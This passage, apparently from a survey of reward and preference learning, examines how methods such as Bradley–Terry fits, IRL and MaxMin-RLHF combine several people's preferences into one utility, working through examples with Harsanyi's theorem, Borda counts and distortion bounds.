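Ten of the 15 participants sometimes chose different actions at the same level and stage depending on their past winnings. No Markovian model can fit those answers. But participants who answered a long list of questions inconsistently would produce the same pattern, and the money was imaginary, so the finding is better evidence against the usual IRL model than for this particular replacement.

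The researchers also measured how far each participant's plan fell short of the best possible expected utility under different versions of U. The average shortfall was 28% for a straight line, 13% for a square root and 45% for a square. The measure favours the square root, so its smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily show that people avoid risk. Someone certain to earn 61% of the maximum would fall short by 39% on a straight line but only 22% on a square root, whatever their attitude to risk. Two participants' plans fitted all the utilities almost perfectly, which illustrates how little one environment can reveal.

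Each participant also answered standard-gamble questions. The utilities from those answers had an average shortfall of 22%, so attitudes measured in single choices did not carry over well to sequences of choices.

### The six cases compared

| Case | What determines the order | What determines the size of differences | Dependence on history | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes | How often drivers take each route | The same frequencies, with the noise fixed in advance | None | Assumed neutral |
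| Seats | The chosen seat beats imagined ones | A margin chosen by the researchers | None | Not modelled |
| Folding videos | Time | Nothing | None when comparing only first and last frames, but strong with Kendall's τ | Not modelled, or an average of τ |
| Demonstrations, then questions | Demonstrations and answers | The values of β chosen by the researchers | Only if a feature records it | Assumed neutral |
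| Ranked demonstrations | A person's ranking, or the amount of added noise | Mislabelled clips and the length of training | None | Assumed neutral |
| Task progress from video | Time | Elapsed time, or the average length of each stage | Recent frames, in many models | Assumed neutral |

Only the taxi study and the questions in DemPref infer the size of utility differences from people's choices, and both rely on the noise model to do so. Xie and colleagues, who need only an order over states to define a task, come closest to a purely ordinal utility. Their planner still averages τ when outcomes are uncertain, although the demonstrations don't show that people would accept a lower chance of success for a higher average τ.

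None of the six methods uses people's choices between gambles, so none measures attitudes to risk. A progress model, for example, may give a half-folded shirt a score of 0.5 because the job is half done. But if the owner would swap that shirt for a 10% chance of a folded one and a 90% chance of a crumpled one, the half-folded shirt's utility on the same scale is at most 0.1.

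## Whose preferences the learned utility represents

Most of the six methods fit a single utility function to data from several people. If those people want different things, one function can't represent them all, so the method has to settle the disagreement, often in a way nobody deliberately chose.

### How people end up in one function

Shukla and colleagues write that their shirt-folding robot learns utility "from aggregating human preferences". If each video adds one inequality, someone who contributes ten videos has ten times the weight of someone who contributes one, and how strongly each person prefers a result has no effect. Suppose half the videos end with a flat rectangle and half with a rolled-up shirt. Both results rank above an unfolded shirt, but no video contains both, so the data include no comparison between them. The robot will make whichever one the network happens to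 score higher.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can hide disagreement between people by averaging their preferences. Suppose half of a city's taxi drivers choose the motorway 88% of the time and the other half choose it 12% of the time. Half of all trips then use the motorway, so a single set of weights fitted to all the drivers would imply that they are indifferent, even though each of them has a clear preference.

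According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), most earlier IRL work assumes one expert, and fitting a separate reward to each of several experts uses data inefficiently. Its method gives all experts the same reward but lets each discount the future differently. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, also look for a shared goal behind different strategies. These approaches suit people who pursue the same goal in different ways, but they don't settle what a robot should do when people's goals conflict.

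Comparison methods also combine the preferences of different people. Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward function to all their raters' answers. When T-REX used human votes on Atari videos, it trained the reward network only on the majority's answers.

### A majority with mild preferences

Suppose 60% of people prefer fold A to fold B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 5. Each person compares the two folds once and follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

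1. People in the first group pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. People in the second group pick A only 0.7% of the time.
2. Across everyone, A wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 53% of comparisons.
3. A single Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks A first, with a utility log(0.531/0.469) ≈ 0.12 higher than B's.
4. If each person's less preferred fold counts as 0, A gives an average utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per person and B gives 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The sum of utilities favours B.

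The fitted gap of 0.12 matches no one in the example, since everyone prefers one option by at least 2 units. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person described by such a fit a "mythical user".

The fit goes wrong because choice probabilities level off as the utility gap grows. Raising the gap from 2 to 5 makes a preference two and a half times as strong, but raises the chance of picking the favourite only from 88% to 99%. When answers are noisier (lower β), the probabilities stay closer to linear in the gap. At β = 0.5, A wins only 47% of comparisons and the fit correctly ranks B first. As β grows, people pick their favourite more consistently, and A's share approaches 60%, the proportion of people who prefer A.

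A pooled score can therefore rank options by the sum of utilities if people answer very noisily, though distinguishing a 47% share from 50% then takes many answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted order also matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. This condition is plausible for small differences in taste, but it fails when one option matters enormously to a few people and slightly to everyone else.

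### Harsanyi's theorem

Why should the sum of utilities be the standard at all? As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers who want AI to follow people's combined preferences often cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions:

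- The overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- So does the ranking of gambles for each individual.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

If all three hold, the overall ranking follows the expected value of

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

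where Uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights w are positive and the same for every outcome x.

By the third condition, two outcomes that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall utility depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and its overall utility must also be the average of the two overall utilities. The same is true for any other odds, with the averages weighted to match. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference, has this property.

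The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with the same chance of being each person in society. But equal weights mean little unless the utilities share a unit, and people's choices between gambles don't determine that unit. Dividing the second group's utilities by 5 changes none of their choices, but it reduces their preference for B from 5 units to 1, and the sum then favours A by 1.2 to 0.4.

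Harsanyi's observer is supposed to set the unit by empathy, comparing life as one person with life as another. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can do this fully. Alice might take on some of the features that shaped Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all. A more mechanical solution is to set everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. With only two folds, the sum again just counts the people who prefer each one, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

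Reward learning instead compares people's utilities by assuming that everyone has the same β. The second group picks B 99.3% of the time, which implies a gap of 5 if β is 1 and a gap of 1 if β is 5. Assuming the same β for everyone can therefore make people who answer carefully look as if they care a lot. An engineer who sets one β for all raters has decided how to compare their utilities, probably without meaning to.

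There are other ways to resist the theorem:

- **Different beliefs.** Suppose two people share a jumper and both want the robot to wash it hot. One wants it to shrink and is sure it will, and the other wants it to stay the same size and is sure it won't. Their agreement is a poor reason for a hot wash. Mongin and Pivato explain that Harsanyi's result does not extend well to cases where people assign different probabilities.
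- **Equality.** A sum is indifferent to who gets the utility. If two people would gain equally from the only robot, it treats giving the robot to one of them outright as no worse than tossing a coin, though many people would find the coin toss fairer.
- **Welfare.** The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark deny that the theorem supports utilitarianism, because utilities derived from gambles need not measure welfare. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise scale for these utilities to misrepresent. That answers the objection about scale within one person's life, but it does not provide a common unit for different people.

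### Pooled comparisons are a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people compare random pairs from more than two options, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number observed, just as predicted feature counts equal observed ones in maximum-entropy IRL. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so the options with the most wins must have the highest scores.

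Suppose there is a third fold, C, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | A | B | C |
| 40% of people | B | C | A |

1. A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its Borda count is 60%.
2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%.
3. C wins 40% against A and none against B, which averages 20%.

Fold B comes first, but A would have won without C, even though each person's preference between A and B is the same in both cases. An engineer who chooses which folds to show people therefore has some influence over which one the robot learns to make.

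Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Social choice theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters of AI systems can too.

The researchers worry most about minorities. In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users mark down answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need. A Borda count gives too little weight to very strong preferences, but they also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences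 could be dangerous.

Better methods of fitting the data cannot fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons are not always enough to rank options by average utility. They suggest learning a distribution of scores for each option, which shows where people disagree. Ranking options by a score near the bottom of the distribution favours those that few people would strongly object to. When they applied this method to chatbot data that mixed ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of manipulative prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher fell from 25% to 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

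### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues put a number on the damage. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and define a method's distortion as

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility the method achieves,

in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the two-fold example, dividing the utilities by 5 makes A worth 0.4 to the first group and B worth 1 to the second, and β becomes 5. B averages 0.4 and A averages 0.24, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.67.

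Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person answers one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is 2.53 when β = 5. To see why, suppose about 20% of people value one special fold at 1 and every other fold at 0. The remaining 80% value the special fold at 0 and every other fold at 0.1. The special fold then wins half its comparisons, because the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Comparisons between any two other folds are also 50–50. Every answer looks like a coin toss, so nothing in the data identifies the special fold, although its average utility is about 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

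One voting rule achieves this limit. A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture beats it in more than half of comparisons. (The version for language models is called Nash learning from human feedback.) The proof uses a straight-line bound on the choice curve. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

P(u preferred to v) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv),

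where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2)/β. Averaging over people turns u and v into average utilities. The lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best option, so the left side averages at least 0. Hence L times the lottery's average utility is at least ℓ times the best option's, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above.

A single Bradley–Terry fit has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion can be close to β when β is large, but never exceeds the square of the maximal lottery's limit, so it is at most 6.4 when β = 5. This guarantee assumes that the program draws the two options in each pair independently, and for some other ways of choosing pairs, the distortion has no upper limit. Developers of language models usually keep the trained model close to its original behaviour. The distortion of a single fit can then grow exponentially with β, while the maximal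 lottery's limit stays the same.

These are worst cases, and the ratio also depends on the zero point. If the first group valued A at 1 and B at 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0, the answers would be the same and everyone would gain or lose as much from the robot's choice as before. But the ratio in the example would drop from 1.67 to 1.27. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how badly a robot serves people.

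### Other ways to decide

The two-fold example gives a different outcome for each way of handling the disagreement.

| Method | What people get | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry fit, or a maximal lottery | A for everyone | 1.2 |
| Sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | A for everyone | 1.2 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A 71% of the time, B 29% | 1.43 |
| Sum of utilities | B for everyone | 2.0 |
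| A separate utility for each person | Everyone's own favourite | 3.2 |

The maximal lottery picks A because A wins more than half its comparisons with B. Changing the voting rule therefore does not help a minority with strong preferences when there are only two options. When no option beats all the others, the rule picks at random, which a household might find odd in a robot that puts away its dishes.

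### A utility for each person

Learning a separate utility for each person avoids the conflict when each person can have their own result. This takes more data, since a robot that needs 15 answers to learn one person's preferences needs 15 from every new user. For robots that learn from several people, Bıyık's compromise is to fit a mixture of a few rewards to rankings of trajectories. Rankings help because they show which preferences go together in one person, which a single anonymous comparison can't show. In one of the test tasks, a robot arm puts a banana on a shelf.

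Robot researchers have mostly studied personal preferences about style. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), people ranked the ways a robot arm handed them objects and the gestures a small social robot used to show happiness, sadness or anger. The program learned each participant's preferences separately. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) observes that this kind of research has focused more on how accurate the learned preferences are than on what teaching the robot is like for the user.

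Users can also show what they prefer without answering questions. With *PECAN* (2024), people click on points in a map of driving styles and watch how the simulated car behaves until they find a style they like. This suits preferences that people can recognise quickly and that vary in only a couple of ways.

Personalising a robot can make it worse at its task. In a study with a real robot, *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) trained a reward model for each participant. After its policy was retrained on these rewards, the robot slowed down for cautious users but sometimes stopped the spoon too far from the mouth. Participants found the behaviour more personal but were not more satisfied overall. They were more satisfied with a second method, which left the robot's existing skills unchanged and adapted how it used them.

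*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns at the level of groups, which takes less data than learning about each individual. People can belong to several groups at once, such as an age group and a level of expertise. From one comparison per person, the algorithm learns a policy that depends on group membership and matches the best possible distortion limit within every group at the same time. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the number needed.

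The researchers tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-served of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single maximal lottery and 1.12 for serving coffee at random. The single lottery was optimal for the population as a whole, but it served at least one group worse than random choice did. The algorithm has to know each person's groups in training and in use, which in a home could mean storing the age or health of everyone the robot serves.

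Learning a separate model for each group or person doesn't help when people share the result. A robot can fold each person's shirts differently, but it can only set one temperature for the living room.

### Protecting the worst-off

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward must fall short for some groups, and that the minimum shortfall is larger for smaller groups with more distinctive preferences. In one of their experiments, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A language model trained on a single reward learned from all the raters wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

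Their method estimates which group each rater belongs to, fits a reward to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains a policy to maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. In the two-fold example, making A with probability q gives the first group an average reward of 2q and the second 5(1 − q). The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 5/7, where each group averages 1.43.

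The method ignores how many people are in each group. If only 1% of people preferred B, the robot would still make B 29% of the time, and average utility would be 1.43, compared with 1.98 if it always made A. The method also depends on comparing utilities between people as much as summing them does. In this example, the robot mostly makes A because the group that prefers A has the milder preference, so it gains less from getting its way and counts as worse off.

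The forum essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends the plain sum of people's utilities against concerns about equality. It argues that people's intuitions about distributing goods don't carry over to distributing utility. This is partly right, because a utility function can already reflect that a tenth shirt matters less than a first. But the argument depends on a common unit for adding different people's utilities, and preference comparisons don't provide one.

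### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only evidence of what matters. Preferences change over time and with context. Some options may also be incomparable, in which case no single number represents what the person thinks of them.

They add that ratings often don't express the rater's own preferences. A person who checks whether a chatbot's answer is harmless is judging it against a standard. Likewise, Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer an upright robot, and the raters may not have cared how it stood.

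Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align an AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should respect its user's values, admit when it doesn't know them, and refuse to harm others. Giving everyone an equal vote is not always the right way to set such standards. In judging harm, developers might rely most on the people who would suffer it, who also tend to know more about it. By that reasoning, a patient's view of how fast a feeding robot should move would count for more than an onlooker's.

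The objection has little force for most tasks in robotics experiments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and folding a shirt is surely such a task. The objection applies more to a robot that looks after a household, where tidiness may conflict with someone's privacy or independence.

A defender of preferences can also appeal to Harsanyi. If a robot's standards produce a ranking that meets his three conditions, the robot is maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, even if nobody describes it that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this conclusion by denying that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether rationality requires those axioms.

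People disagree about standards as well as about folds, and they may not agree on a standard even after negotiating. If a robot learns a standard from many people's judgements with a single Bradley–Terry fit, it is still using a Borda count, and a majority with mild preferences can still outvote a minority with much more at stake.
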